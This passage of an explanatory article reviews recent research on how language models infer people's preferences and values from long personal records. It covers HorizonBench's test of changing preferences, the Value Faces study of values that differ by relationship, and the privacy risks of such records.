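
The researchers also tested whether three versions of GPT-5, an older model, could infer preferences in one part of life from records of other parts. Removing all entertainment from the record lowered accuracy on questions about leisure by 12.8 points, so the models could not infer these preferences well from other activities. Removing waking, naps and bedtimes lowered accuracy on questions about daily routine by only 0.7 points, and removing exercise and social events lowered accuracy on questions about social life and well-being by 2.5 points. The models could apparently work out most of these answers from the rest of the record. Questions that spanned several parts of life were the hardest, and even GPT-6 Astra with the survey summary got only 67.1 per cent of them right.

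Another task came closer to testing motives. Ten models had to predict when participants would want an assistant's help, and why. The reasons the models predicted matched the participants' own at most 40 per cent of the time.

The survey covered topics such as food, work, travel and shopping, so the results don't show whether a model could infer a commitment that might come up once in ten years. Three quarters of the participants were in the United States. The models clearly captured something about people's everyday preferences in general and learned somewhat more about each individual's, but they learned far less from the real events than the headline figure of 55 per cent suggests.

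### Preferences that change during the record

A month is too short for most people's preferences to change much. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users who talk to an assistant for six months. In its main example, a woman who used to like Socratic discussion comes to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but not the change in her preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

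The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, of which 59 per cent concern a preference that has changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent right, and ten did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores below chance were possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When a model made a mistake, it chose the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for stable ones. Failing to notice change was therefore a consistent problem, but it explained only a small part of the models' poor performance.

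A smaller test separated finding the evidence from understanding it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 200 questions using only the relevant conversations and did no better than with the full six months. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Searching the history for relevant passages lowered accuracy for all five models tested, because a conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about being liked. A general user model that looks up related statements could miss changes for the same reason.

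But it may be sensible for a model to assume that an old preference still holds. To set how often the simulated users changed, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, before the experience and again two weeks later. Between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5 per cent of 470 cases. By this measure, someone who knew only that an event had happened would be right more than four times in five to predict no large change. Relying on the old preference is harder to justify once the simulated user has expressed her new one, and the models often got those questions wrong too.

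### Different values with different people

Someone can also show different values on the same day, depending on who she is with. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, studied this with 18 people who provided 79 chat logs, each with one person or group. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, achievement and security, or recorded that there was no evidence. The system then averaged the ratings for each relationship, giving conversation $i$ the weight

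$$w_i = \left(0.2 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{\text{insight}_i}{100}\right) \cdot \frac{\text{confidence}_i}{100}$$

Here the model gives two scores from 0 to 100. The insight score is for how much the conversation reveals about the person's values in general, and the confidence score is for how sure the model is about the particular value. Suppose the commuter and her brother spend an evening discussing who will look after their father, and the model rates her benevolence at 5, with an insight score of 100 and a confidence score of 90. It rates her benevolence at 2 in a brief exchange about dinner, with an insight score of 0 and the same confidence. The two ratings get weights of 0.9 and 0.18, so their weighted average is 4.5, compared with 3.5 if both counted equally.

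The resulting profiles differed between relationships. Given a new conversation, a simple program used the profiles to identify the right relationship 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. Before seeing their results, participants were asked in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. When they chose one, their choice matched the system's 71.2 per cent of the time. The researchers had asked about the largest differences they found, so agreement would probably be lower for an average comparison.

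One man's messages expressed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. An agent that had read only the log of the project he led might have concluded that he cared about being in charge, when he was doing what the role required. Topics have a similar effect. Members of a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible will express a lot of achievement, whatever they value elsewhere. Koo and colleagues therefore argue that the values someone expresses in a relationship are not simply a noisy measure of the values she holds. Averaging over all her relationships wouldn't necessarily reveal the values she holds, because the average depends on whom she writes to most.

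Some of the most important evidence may not be in writing. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything serious. Written messages can also be misleading. In another log, threatening religious language turned out to be a joke about the film *The Exorcist*. A third participant found that his friendship became more polite as the system's rating of his benevolence rose, and he thought they would be better friends with less politeness. A model that treats kindness as a sign of closeness could therefore fail to identify the people he is closest to.

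### The privacy of long records

A record detailed enough to reveal someone's values also contains much that they may not want anyone to see. To protect such records, Shaikh and colleagues used open models so that people could eventually run the whole system on their own computers, though in their study the models ran on secure servers. Koo and colleagues replaced names before the model read any messages and deleted the text afterwards. These measures protect the raw record better than the conclusions a model draws from it. Knowing that someone constantly compares his salary with his friends' would be valuable to an advertiser even without the screenshots. Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use their method for surveillance or persuasion.

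An agent's behaviour can also reveal what it has concluded about its user. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed that outsiders who deal with a personalised agent can infer some of what it knows about its user from its choices, without seeing its records. An agent that serves its user's values well will tend to reveal them to anyone who watches it for long enough, as the user's own behaviour does.

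Privacy concerns also affect which evidence an agent gets. In the pilot sessions for Value Faces, several people held back conversations they considered too sensitive, even though they knew the researchers wouldn't keep the text. Koo and colleagues suspect that people express their values most strongly in some of the relationships they leave out. If the commuter had spent a winter helping a friend through a breakdown, those messages could reveal more about her loyalty than years of ordinary chat, but she might well decide they weren't hers to share.
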